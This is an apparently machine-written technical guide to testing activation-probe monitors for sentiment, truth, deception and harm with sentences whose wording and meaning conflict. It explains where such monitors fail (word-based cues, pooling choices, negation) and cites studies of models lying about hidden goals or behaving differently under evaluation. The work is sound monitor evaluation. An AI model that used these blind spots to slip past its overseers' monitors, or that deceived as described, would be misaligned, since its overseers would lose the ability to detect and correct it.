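# Testing activation monitors with sentences whose words and meaning point opposite ways

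## What activation monitors read and what a polarity inversion is

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it runs. It flags a text or an action when those numbers suggest a property the developer wants to catch, such as falsehood or harmful intent. These monitors often score very well on their builders' own test data. In ordinary data, however, a text's wording and meaning nearly always point the same way. Unhappy reviews contain unhappy words, and requests for help with a crime contain criminal vocabulary. A monitor that reacts only to vocabulary can therefore score as well as one that reacts to meaning. Sentences whose words and meaning point opposite ways can distinguish the two kinds of monitor.

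### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then adds its output to that vector in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the running total at one token and one layer.

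An activation picks up context through attention, the part of a layer that moves information from one token's residual stream to another's. In the usual kind of language model, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation can't hold information about tokens that come after it. In "The soup was not good", the activation at "good" reflects little more than the word itself in the earliest layers. Some layers later, it may also reflect the "not" that came before. The information about "good" can still be there, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays unless a later layer removes it. A middle-layer activation can therefore carry both the positive word and the negative meaning of the sentence, and a classifier could pick up either.

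### From an activation to a monitor

A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label. The language model itself stays as it is. The researcher gathers texts with known labels, say a thousand favourable and a thousand unfavourable film reviews, runs the model on them and saves the activations at a chosen layer. A linear probe then computes a score

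s(h) = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length and b is a constant. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses this form for harmfulness and dishonesty, with a score above zero as the sign of trouble. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

There are two common ways to find w. One is to average the activations of each class and subtract one average from the other. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), 100 labelled examples per class were enough to find the harmful-intent direction this way. The other is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until 1/(1 + e^(−s)), read as a probability, fits the labels as closely as possible. Neither method favours meaning over wording. If the favourable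 reviews differ from the unfavourable ones in vocabulary as well as opinion, the difference between the averages includes both, and logistic regression uses whatever combination of the two predicts the training labels.

To turn the probe into a monitor, we set a threshold and flag any text whose score exceeds it. The right threshold depends on which mistakes are worse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed cyberattack request.

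One reason developers want such monitors is that they need little extra compute. The model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe adds computation. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes that Google runs on Gemini, stress this point. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a compute saving of six orders of magnitude over language-model monitors of similar accuracy.

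The other reason is that activations might reveal what the output hides. Mahadik and Skapars (2026) argue in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that reading the text is not enough when models sometimes deceive strategically or change their behaviour under evaluation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. One denial is true and the other is a lie, but with the reasoning removed the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader cannot tell from the text which model is lying. Their probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. It was a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens at once, so the result is stronger evidence that the activations contain the information than that a linear probe could extract it.

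Common targets for probes are sentiment, truth, deception and harm. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes for three of them: the sentiment of film reviews, the correctness of a model's answers, and violence or harassment in text. Truth and deception are easy to confuse, but deception depends on what the speaker believes, while a truth probe should respond to whether a statement is correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues target statements that the model believes to be false, and note that such statements can happen to be true. Deception may also be several different things. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes matched to a particular type of deception could do much better than a single universal probe.

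### Word polarity and meaning polarity

In sentiment analysis, *Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2009) distinguishes a word's prior polarity, the value a sentiment dictionary would list for it, from its contextual polarity, the value of the expression in which it appears. The same distinction works for whole texts and for properties other than sentiment. A text's word polarity is the label its words suggest when read without context, and its meaning polarity is the label the text deserves when understood in context. A polarity inversion is a text in which the two disagree. People can judge polarity both with and without context. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (2026), participants judged 50 words in isolation and later judged each one again in two different contexts.

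Negation is the simplest source of inversions, as in "the soup was not good." The negating word need not be next to the word it reverses, as in "no one thinks that it's good." It also does not always reverse the meaning, since "not only good but amazing" is praise. The last two examples come from Wilson and colleagues.

Sarcasm reverses a sentence's meaning without any grammatical marker. *iSarcasm* (2019), a dataset of tweets that their own writers marked as sarcastic, gives the example "I love sleeping in airports". The word "love" is positive, and readers can recognize the complaint only if they know what airports are like. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) describes sarcasm as a "statement polarity inverter", but it also lists a variety with neutral wording ("... and I am the king of Egypt"), which has little word polarity to invert.

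A domain-reversed term is a word that switches between good and bad when it moves from everyday use to a particular field. For example, "Your nodes are positive" is bad news after cancer surgery. *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues, 2022) tested this sentence and others on 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair. Two thirds understood that the cancer had spread, 96% knew that a negative cancer screening was good news, and only 21% realised that an "impressive" X-ray was bad news. People who know the medical meaning can still react to the everyday one. A patient in *Patient Recommendations for the Content and Design of Electronic Returns* knew that a negative HIV test is good, but still described a gut-wrenching first reaction to the word "negative".

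Euphemism replaces an unpleasant expression with a mild one, as in "We had the dog put to sleep". In *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022) replaced euphemisms with blunt wording, such as "poor" for "low-income". This raised a sentiment classifier's negative score by 54.6% on average but lowered its positive score by only 11.3%. The result suggests that euphemism mostly makes wording less negative rather than more positive, so it tends to produce a weaker conflict between words and meaning than sarcasm does.

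The other properties have inversions of their own. The examples in this table are invented.

| Property | Text | Word polarity | Meaning polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | "The soup was not good." | positive | negative |
| Truth | "Paris is not in Japan." | false | true |
| Deception | "Honestly, every test passed." (The writer knows that two failed.) | honest | deceptive |
| Harm | "How do I blow up a balloon without a pump?" | harmful | harmless |

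In a sample of news text, Wilson and colleagues compared each sentiment word's dictionary polarity with its polarity in context. Where both were clearly positive or negative, they agreed in 993 of 1,214 cases, or 82%. Of the 221 exceptions, 181 were positive words inside negative expressions. These counts are for single words. Agreement is probably higher over a whole sentence or review, because other words will often outweigh the misleading one.

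### Two explanations for one good score

Suppose a crude scorer counts the good and bad words in each sentence, using a fixed list of each, and labels the sentence positive if the good words outnumber the bad. On 100 ordinary sentences, 95 of which have words and meaning that agree, it gets 95 right. On 100 inverted sentences, it gets none right, because it always reports the word polarity, which is always wrong there. Tossing a coin would get about 50 right. Now suppose a second scorer judges sentences by their meaning but mislabels five in every hundred for unrelated reasons. It gets about 95 right on both sets, so only the inverted set separates the two scorers.

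A probe's high score on ordinary data is likewise consistent with two hypotheses. If the probe follows words, it should go wrong systematically on inverted sentences. If it follows meaning, it should do about as well on inverted sentences as on congruent ones, where word polarity and meaning polarity agree.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first hypothesis holds for harm probes. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on data like the training data, but a simple statistical classifier that saw only words and short word sequences reached 84% to 100% on the same data. The probes could therefore be relying on words, though the comparison does not prove that they are. Their many false alarms on harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" are more direct evidence. This reliance can come from the training data. When McKenzie and colleagues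 asked GPT-4o to write examples of conversations with high and low stakes, the first batch relied too heavily on particular words. They changed how they generated examples and used a classifier that ignores word order to remove those whose vocabulary revealed the label.

Many probes probably fall between the two hypotheses. An activation can carry both the word and the verdict, so w can respond to both, and "not good" may then score somewhere between "good" and "bad". *Emo-H2A* (2026), which uses a language model's activations to drive a robot's face, tests this kind of case with 200 triplets. Each triplet places the same positive quotation after a favourable event and after an adverse one, and adds a literally negative quotation after the adverse event. The pleasantness readout was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version than for the sincere one, so it did not depend on the quoted words alone.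 But the description of an adverse event also contains negative words, and a scorer that counted words over the whole text would also have given a lower score. The result therefore shows that the readout is sensitive to context, but not necessarily to meaning. To estimate how much each polarity contributes, a tester has to vary the two independently.

### AUROC, false positives and pooling

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (one with the property the probe looks for) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On inverted items alone,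 the word counter would have an AUROC of 0 because it would rank every positive example below every negative one.

AUROC doesn't measure how well a monitor performs at the particular threshold it uses in practice. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless or honest texts that the monitor flags at that threshold. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would produce 10,000 false alarms a day. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best language-model monitor in their comparison caught 55%.

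A text has many tokens, each with its own activation, and pooling is the rule that reduces these activations, or their scores, to one. A monitor may use only the last token, the mean over all tokens, or the maximum. For a linear probe, averaging the activations before scoring gives the same result as averaging the scores, but with the maximum the order matters. Pooling matters a lot for inversions because each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. In "The soup was wonderful, said nobody", the activation at "wonderful" cannot reflect the last two words, and a monitor that takes the highest score may use the score from that token. Using the last token at least avoids this problem, because it comes after everything that could change the meaning.

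Published comparisons disagree on the best pooling rule. McKenzie and colleagues found the last token consistently poor and the mean among the best. Tillman and Mossing, who used other tasks and rescaled the activations before averaging, found the mean substantially worse than the last token. The pooling rule also affects what the probe learns. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that last-token and maximum pooling at the same layer gave directions almost at right angles, although both separated harmful from harmless prompts. A test result therefore applies only to a probe with a specific layer and pooling rule, and changing either calls for a new test.

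## Writing the test items

Every test item has a word polarity and a meaning polarity, each of which can be good or bad. This gives a two-by-two table. The two polarities match in congruent items, which fill two cells, and differ in inversions, which fill the other two. The sentences below fill the table for negation, and the property being tested is whether a sentence brings good or bad news.

| | Good word | Bad word |
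|---|---|---|
| Good news | The vase that is not on the shelf is intact. | The vase that is on the shelf is not broken. |
| Bad news | The vase that is on the shelf is not intact. | The vase that is not on the shelf is broken. |

With the simpler congruent items "The vase is intact" and "The vase is broken", only the inversions would contain "not". If the probe did worse on the inversions, the tester couldn't tell whether the cause was the conflict between words and meaning or just the presence of "not". The test also needs both inversions, because a probe that treats "not" as a bad word gets "not intact" right by luck and is only wrong on "not broken".

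The two sentences in each column contain the same words in a different order. A lexical baseline based only on which words occur must give both the same score, so it classifies exactly two of the four sentences correctly. A baseline that uses word pairs could still learn "not broken", so the wording should vary from item to item. The word that carries the polarity comes last in all four sentences so that the activation there can reflect everything before it.

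Each type of inversion should fill all four cells in the same way:

| Type | Good or mild words, good news | Good or mild words, bad news | Bad words, good news | Bad words, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | We waited two minutes for a table. "Such fast service," said Ana. | We waited two hours for a table. "Such fast service," said Ana. | We waited two minutes for a table. "Such slow service," said Ana. | We waited two hours for a table. "Such slow service," said Ana. |
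| Domain-reversed term | The film reviews came back positive. | The throat swabs came back positive. | The throat swabs came back negative. | The film reviews came back negative. |
| Euphemism and harsh wording | The bakery let its night staff go home early. | The bakery let its night staff go. | The restart killed the frozen program. | The frost killed the tomato plants. |

For a truth monitor, the rows become true and false, and "Paris is not in Japan" takes the place of "not broken".

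Sampling from ordinary text would fill these cells very unevenly. Loughran and McDonald observe in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011) that companies often put bad news in negated good words ("did not benefit") but rarely put good news in negated bad ones ("not downgraded"). The news text that Wilson and colleagues studied had the same imbalance. Test writers therefore have to create the items that express good news in bad words, and these items are the most likely to sound odd.

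### Templates and edits

Researchers worked out the main ways of producing such items around 2020, when they were testing ordinary text classifiers.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that tests a classifier on one language skill at a time, such as handling negation. Much of it relies on templates. If "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" has five negations, four verbs and ten things, it produces 200 sentences. One commercial sentiment system failed on 76% of the sentences from this template. Templates take little effort to write, but 200 sentences from one template are close to a single item repeated 200 times, so a good test needs many templates. CheckList also tests how far a score moves after edits that should not change it, such as swapping one city for another.

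Editing real text gives more varied items. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes how experts made small changes to existing test items that usually changed the correct label. For most of the ten datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand items. A film review classifier built on the language model BERT scored 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the classifier's drop was not simply because the edited reviews were harder to understand.

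Gardner and colleagues also advise against looking at a model's outputs while writing test items, because the items then come to reflect that model's quirks. For a monitor, this means writing all the items before scoring any of them. They add that such a set can show that a model fails but not that it succeeds, since nobody can write every sentence close to a given one.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and change nothing unnecessary. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents. The accuracy of one neural classifier trained on the original reviews fell from 79.3% on original reviews to 55.7% on revised ones.

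Neither collection is a ready-made test of polarity inversions, because most of the sentiment edits the two papers show change the polar words along with the meaning. In one example from Kaushik and colleagues, a "thoroughly captivating" film becomes "thoroughly mind numbing", and a word counter would label both versions correctly. A writer of inversions therefore also needs to leave the polar word in place while changing the meaning.

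### Negation

A test that uses only "not" covers just one of many English negation cues. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists 214 of them: 167 words with a negating prefix or suffix ("uncomfortable"), 36 single words ("without", "deny") and 11 phrases ("no longer"). In the paper's Wikipedia sample, "not" made up 42% of the single-word cases and "forbid" only 0.03%, so a random sample of sentences will contain many with "not" and hardly any with the rarer cues. It is better to set a quota for each kind of cue. Automatic searches for cues also need checking by hand. For example, "absence" begins like "atypical" but has no negating prefix, and a search for "no" will also find "no longer" unless it looks for the longer phrase first.

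Prefixes and suffixes can mislead a probe if the model's tokenizer separates them from their stems. "Unhappy" is a congruent item even though it looks like a negated good word, because people who see it alone call it bad and its meaning is bad too. But it can still mislead the probe if the tokenizer splits it into "un" and "happy". To test for this, a writer can compare "unhappy" with "painless" and "flawless", whose stems are bad but whose meanings are good.

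Negating verbs often have their own polarity. "Failed to impress" contains one bad word and one good one, so its word polarity is unclear. "Failed to disappoint" is a better item, since both words are bad and the meaning is good.

The writer also has to check which part of the sentence the negation covers. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues give the example "Not the first time that they pulled that off" in *Language models are not naysayers* (2023). Here "not" applies only to "the first time", and they did pull it off. Similarly, "Not for the first time, the soup was good" is praise. Sentences like this are useful for the congruent cells because they contain "not" but their meaning has the same polarity as their words.

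The distance between the negation and the polar word should also vary, as should their order. Ribeiro and colleagues placed asides between the two in some items and put the negation at the end in others, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Four of the five sentiment systems they tested failed on at least 84% of the sentences with a final negation, while the fifth failed on 7%. Those systems are long out of date, but sentences of this form are still a good test for monitors. Activations before "wasn't" can't reflect the negation, so the result may depend heavily on the pooling rule.

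Negation doesn't always reverse a meaning. Soup that is "not excellent" may still be good, because the phrase rules out only the top of the scale. Similarly, Truong and colleagues point out that "not unattractive" does not imply "attractive". Ribeiro and colleagues accepted "positive" or "neutral" as correct for "The food is not poor". A test with two labels can avoid the problem by using words with no middle ground, such as intact and broken, or passed and failed. Words on a scale can go in a separate set, where the tester checks whether the monitor scores "not excellent" between "excellent" and "terrible", as readers would.

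A last useful control is the negated neutral sentence, such as "This aircraft is not private". If adding "not" to a neutral sentence changes a sentiment probe's score a lot, the probe is reacting to the word itself.

### Sarcasm

The most reliable way to write sarcasm is to put the same remark after two different events. The sarcasm triplets in *Emo-H2A* do this, but their descriptions of the bad event contain negative words. In the restaurant items above, the two contexts differ only in "minutes" and "hours", neither of which is a sentiment word.

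The word "hours" is still a clue to the label because it always goes with bad news. Adding a setting in which longer is better removes this clue: "The baby slept for two hours. 'What a good nap,' said Ana." Replacing "hours" with "minutes" makes the remark sarcastic, so neither word predicts the label across the two settings. The event should come before the remark because an activation can't reflect later text.

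Writers often signal sarcasm explicitly. When workers hired by Kaushik and colleagues turned praise into sarcasm, one put "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks and added "who are they kidding?" A probe could learn to detect such signals instead of the remark's meaning, so quotation marks, exclamation marks and openings like "Oh, great" should appear equally often in sincere and sarcastic items, or not at all.

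Items that use bad words for good news are harder to write with irony than with negation. "Such slow service" after a two-minute wait works as a joke between friends, but some readers will take it for a mistake. The writer should draft more of these items than the test needs and expect readers to reject many of them.

### Words that change value in medicine and finance

*The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, separates technical jargon from everyday words that have a special medical meaning. Only the everyday words can produce inversions, because jargon such as "adenocarcinoma" has no everyday polarity to reverse. Everyday words that can do so include "positive", "negative" and "progressive", as in "progressive disease", which means that a cancer is growing. "Unremarkable scan" creates a weaker conflict, because the news is good but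 "unremarkable" is only faintly negative in ordinary use.

The table of examples includes positive and negative throat swabs, and positive and negative film reviews. No single word predicts the label, because "positive" can be good or bad news depending on whether it describes a review or a swab. This type of item is the easiest of the four to balance.

Medical language is harder to label because lay readers misunderstand many of the terms. Gotlieb and colleagues found that 79% of adults at the Minnesota State Fair knew a "progressing" tumour was bad news, while a British study from 2001 had found only 52%. Even confident readers can be wrong. In *Patient's Information Needs and Understanding When Reading Anatomic Pathology Reports*, one patient was sure that "resection margins negative for cancer" meant the tumour was non-cancerous, when it means that the edges of the removed tissue contained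 no cancer cells. The readers who check the labels for these items should know the field.

Even an expert can't label some items, because their value depends on what somebody wants. A positive pregnancy test, for example, can be good or bad news. The writer can leave such cases out or state the wish, as in "Dana had hoped for a baby this year. The test came back positive." Changing "a baby" to "a quiet life" reverses the value without changing the key sentence, so the two versions make a good matched pair.

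The best-documented failure of everyday word lists is in finance. Loughran and McDonald applied a general list of negative words from a Harvard dictionary to 50,115 annual reports that US companies filed from 1994 to 2008. Words that are not usually negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost" and "liability", made up 73.8% of the negative words counted. The list also counted "vice" in "vice president" as negative, and "mine" made up more than a quarter of the negative words in one mining company's report.

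Most of these words become neutral in financial reports, not positive. "The vice president of the mine paid the tax" is a useful control because a probe that follows words might score it as bad news, but its meaning is neutral, so it is not an inversion. Words of change are a better source of inversions. Loughran and McDonald note that the tone of "increase" and "decrease" depends on whether revenues or costs come next. "Profits soared", "costs soared", "costs collapsed" and "profits collapsed" cover the four combinations of a positive or negative verb with good or bad news.

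### Euphemisms and harsh words for harmless things

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts coded language on social media into 11 classes and 33 subclasses according to how the writer hides the meaning. A polarity test should use the classes built from ordinary words, chiefly roundabout descriptions, metaphors and existing words with a new agreed meaning. Some of the other classes rely on altered spelling, sound-alikes or emoji, so items drawn from them would test whether the model can recover the intended word.

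A euphemism is easiest to control when the same phrase also has a literal use. For example, "let its night staff go" is bad news, but adding "home early" makes it good news. The main danger is ambiguity. "The vet put the dog to sleep" may describe a death or an anaesthetic, so the item needs a second sentence to make clear which. Gavidia and colleagues' results suggested that euphemisms also tend to be mild rather than positive, so a tester should expect smaller effects from them and report them separately.

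Programming, sport and comedy use many harsh words for harmless things. People kill a process, execute a script, shoot a portrait and bomb on stage. Some of these phrases are common enough that a model may treat them as fixed expressions, so the set should also include less common ones.

For a harm monitor, two of the four cells need requests that are actually harmful, but the harm can be petty. "How do I read my sister's diary without her noticing?" and "How do I wreck my brother's sandcastle and get away with it?" both have bad aims, but the first uses mild words and the second uses harsh ones. A monitor trained on serious crimes may not react to petty wrongs, so a tester should check that it reacts to the congruent ones, which pair harsh words with a bad aim, before interpreting its results on the others. Published studies of harm monitors have used matched requests with more serious content.

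### Matching length, topic and format

A model might treat a topic as emotionally loaded in good news and bad news alike. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) gives the example of a PhD programme. To rule this out, its flip test keeps the topic the same, reverses the good or bad value and checks whether the gap in scores changes sign. The sign changed in 69% to 85% of cases across three small language models, against 50% by chance. Both sentences in a matched pair should therefore share a topic, names and setting, and these should vary between pairs.

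The members of a pair should have nearly the same number of tokens, as counted by the monitored model's tokenizer, because length can affect the pooled score. When a monitor averages over tokens, one polar word counts for less in a longer text. When it takes the maximum, a longer text has more chances to produce a high score. The members should also have the same final punctuation and format. If one is a message from a user and the other is a line from a report, that alone could cause a difference in scores.

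The items are easier to track in a spreadsheet with one row each, recording the type of inversion, the cell, the pair and the template. Gardner and colleagues recommend labelling items by phenomenon from the start, since sorting the errors afterwards is less reliable. Once the set is complete, the tester can train a lexical baseline on some of the pairs and check whether it predicts the labels of the rest. If it does much better than chance, some words still predict the label.

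### Checking the labels with human readers

Writers know what they meant, so other people should check the labels. Each item has two polarities to check, so some readers should judge the polar word alone and others should judge the complete item.

*Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* shows how much context affects the way people rate a word. University students rated each word as positive, negative, both or neither, first in isolation, so that a sentence could not influence them, and then in a sentence. Their rating changed in 56.8% of 1,617 comparisons. For control words, in sentences meant to preserve the usual reading, it still changed in 19.9%.

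The figure for the control words suggests that roughly a fifth of judgments change when they shouldn't, so one reader per item is not enough. Suppose five readers label each item, and the tester keeps it only if at least four choose the intended label. If each reader independently labels a sound item correctly 80% of the time, this rule keeps 74% of the sound items. It also keeps about 19% of the items on which readers are equally likely to choose either label. It is therefore better to write extra items to replace the rejected ones than to keep doubtful ones.

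Participants were asked to rate the highlighted word and told that a word can stay positive in a negative sentence, so the 56.8% does not measure how often context reverses whole sentences. Readers who check a test should instead be told to judge what the whole text conveys.

The same work includes ratings that help in choosing polar words. All 23 people who rated "kill" in isolation called it negative, so its polarity is clear. "Fire" is a poor choice because 57% called it both positive and negative, and a word whose polarity readers disagree on cannot clearly conflict with its context.

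Two other projects labeled their data in ways worth copying. For a second task, on sentence pairs, Kaushik and colleagues had three new workers check each label and discarded about 9% of the data. Firoozfar and colleagues had two annotators decide from context whether a post was coded before assigning it to a class, so the list of classes could not influence the first decision. The annotators' agreement on that decision was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

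Deception items are an exception because readers can't tell from "Every test passed" alone whether the writer believes it. The label has to come from the set-up, which must establish what the writer knows. Readers can still check that the set-up is clear.

### AIPsy-Affect: emotion without emotion words

Another approach is to remove the telling words. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short texts for studying emotion in language models. The core is 192 stories that each convey one of eight emotions without naming it. They cover six kinds of situation, with four stories for each combination of emotion and situation. In one, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. He picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. The story conveys anger without using the word "angry" or its synonyms.

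Each story has a neutral twin of about the same length, with the same people, objects and setting. In the twin of this one, the fund has grown by four percent and the man updates a spreadsheet. Another 48 texts describe things like a lathe cutting brass in vivid detail but with no human stakes, to catch probes that respond to rich description. The remaining 48 are milder versions of the emotional stories.

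Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the stories, checked them against lists of emotion words and rewrote any that failed. Three automatic tests followed. VADER, a sentiment scorer based on a word list, rated the emotional stories as more negative than their neutral twins. In the second test, a dictionary-based count, emotion words made up 6.0% of the words in the emotional stories and 7.1% in the twins. The third test used a neural network trained to recognise emotions in context. On average, it gave the emotional stories a 44% probability of being emotional, against 24% for the twins. It identified the right emotion in only 5% of the emotional stories, compared with 82.5% of ordinary texts with emotion words.

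Keeman acknowledges several weaknesses. Stories about loathing may give away the answer through dehumanising phrases, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem". Stories about admiration and amazement may be more interesting than their counterparts. One person wrote all the texts, which are in English and in the third person.

The VADER result deserves more weight than Keeman gives it. None of the 441 strongly good or bad words that VADER found names an emotion, and Keeman attributes the difference to words that describe the situation, such as "death" and "died". But a probe can use those words too. Dividing Keeman's test statistics by the number of possible story pairings gives AUROCs of 0.69 for VADER and 0.73 for the neural network. A general-purpose word list thus separates the two sets of stories almost as well as a classifier that uses context, and a lexical baseline trained on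 the stories might do better. A probe that tells the stories from their twins could therefore be relying on words that describe the situation, even though it is not relying on the names of emotions.

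## Where in a model a reversal of meaning shows up

Every polarity inversion contains a cue, such as "not" or an unlucky event, that reverses the meaning the other words suggest. To respond to this cue, a monitor must read activations at the cue or at a later token, because attention carries information only forwards. It must also read a late enough layer, because the model needs several layers to move the information and combine it with the polar word.

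### When the cue comes after the polar word

In "Great, another flat tyre", the cue that the meaning is reversed comes last. "Great, another gold medal" begins with the same two words, so the activations at those words are the same in both sentences at every layer and can differ only from the third word on. The table gives invented scores from a sentiment probe that labels a text positive if its pooled score is above zero. For simplicity, it treats each word as one token and omits the comma.

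| Sentence | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Last token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great, another flat tyre | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.25 | 2.0 |
| Great, another gold medal | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Last-token pooling labels both sentences correctly. Mean pooling does too, but only narrowly for the sarcastic one, and a longer cheerful opening would raise that sentence's mean above zero. Maximum pooling uses the score at "Great" in both cases, so no threshold can separate the two sentences. The probe's score at "tyre" is correct, so the error here comes from the pooling and not from the probe's direction.

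Maximum pooling makes this mistake only when the misleading word has the property that the monitor detects. In a probe for negative sentiment, the signs would be reversed and the maximum would be 2.5 at "tyre", which is correct. That probe would instead fail when an early negative word turns out to be harmless. Harm monitors have the same weakness. In "How to kill a Python process", the activation at "kill" can't reflect what the user wants to kill, because those words come later.

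### How "not" reaches later tokens

When the cue comes first, as in "not good", activations at later words can reflect it, but the model still has to move information about the cue to those words. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They tested six openly available models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is". The correct next word is "frog" for the first prompt and "dog" for the second. A model got a prompt right if it gave the correct word a higher score than the other word.

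The models were right on 92% to 97% of the prompts without negation but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet adding "not" shifted the scores towards the correct word in 95% to 98% of pairs, a percentage that Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity. Such a shift can be too small to change the answer. If "frog" leads by five points without "not" and by one point with it, the model has responded to the negation but still answers "frog". A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the activations lack the reversed meaning, which matters when a tester uses the model's errors to explain a probe's errors.

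Negation shows up early in the model's activations at the negated word. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could detect almost perfectly by layer 4 of 32 whether "not" came before the word.

To find where the information moves to the final token, Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time, so that the final token could attend only to itself and the first token. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they blocked attention around layer 14, rose when they blocked it around layer 17, and changed little when they blocked it in much later layers.

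The information that arrives could work by suppression or construction. Suppression means that the model brings up animals in general and lowers the scores of amphibians. Construction means that it forms a representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of mammals and other suitable animals. Zhou and colleagues found signs of both and argue that construction plays the larger part. They took the attention output at the final token in layers 10 to 18 and listed the ten words that each layer's output promoted most. These included "solid" for "not a gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". In more than 80% of examples, a second language model found at least one word related to the negated concept, such as "not a gas". Among the words that these layers made less likely, it found words related to the original concept, such as "gas", in more than 30% of examples. These results are better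 evidence that construction occurs than that it plays the larger part, because one related word out of 90 is enough to count and more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia".

Attention in somewhat later layers often favoured the answer to the prompt without "not". When Zhou and colleagues blocked all attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. The best starting layer was between 53% and 82% of the way through the model. They chose this layer using the same prompts, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

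### Why detecting "not" is not enough

A monitor that reads layer 4 could detect "not" and still misjudge the sentence. Suppose the activation is simply the sum of one part for the polar word and one part for "not". A linear probe's score is then a sum as well. Let "intact" add a to the score, "broken" subtract a, and "not" add n, which may be negative, with b as the constant:

| Sentence | Meaning | Score |
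|---|---|---|
| The vase is intact. | good news | a + b |
| The vase is not broken. | good news | −a + n + b |
| The vase is not intact. | bad news | a + n + b |
| The vase is broken. | bad news | −a + b |

The two good-news scores and the two bad-news scores have the same sum, n + 2b, so the two good-news sentences can't both score above the two bad-news ones, whatever the values of a, n and b. A probe that gives "not" a negative weight, for example with a = 2, n = −3 and b = 0, gives "not broken" the lowest score.

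A linear probe can get all four cases right only if part of the activation depends on the combination of "not" and the word. The model has to compute that part in some layer. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that the activation of "not Y" at the negated word may well be the sum of "not" and "Y", but that a sum alone can't explain how models understand negation. A non-linear probe could combine "not" and the word itself if its training data covered all four cases. Sentiment and truth probes both face this problem, because a direction that works on affirmative sentences may fail on negated ones.

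### A shared signal at the final token

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. The models repeated the original answer ("Madrid" in this example) in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. Few people would ask such a question, and a model may treat the "not" as a mistake, so the failure rate on ordinary negated text could be lower.

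Yoon and colleagues then traced the negation through Gemma 3-12B, using cases the model had handled correctly. They took one route at a time, swapped the information flowing along it between the negated and plain prompts, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the other prompt's answer. Information from "not" went mainly to words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11. It then passed from these and other words to the final token in layers 22 to 25. Swapping the route from "the capital of" to the final token moved the preference by about 22%, while swapping the direct route from "not" moved it by only 1.3%.

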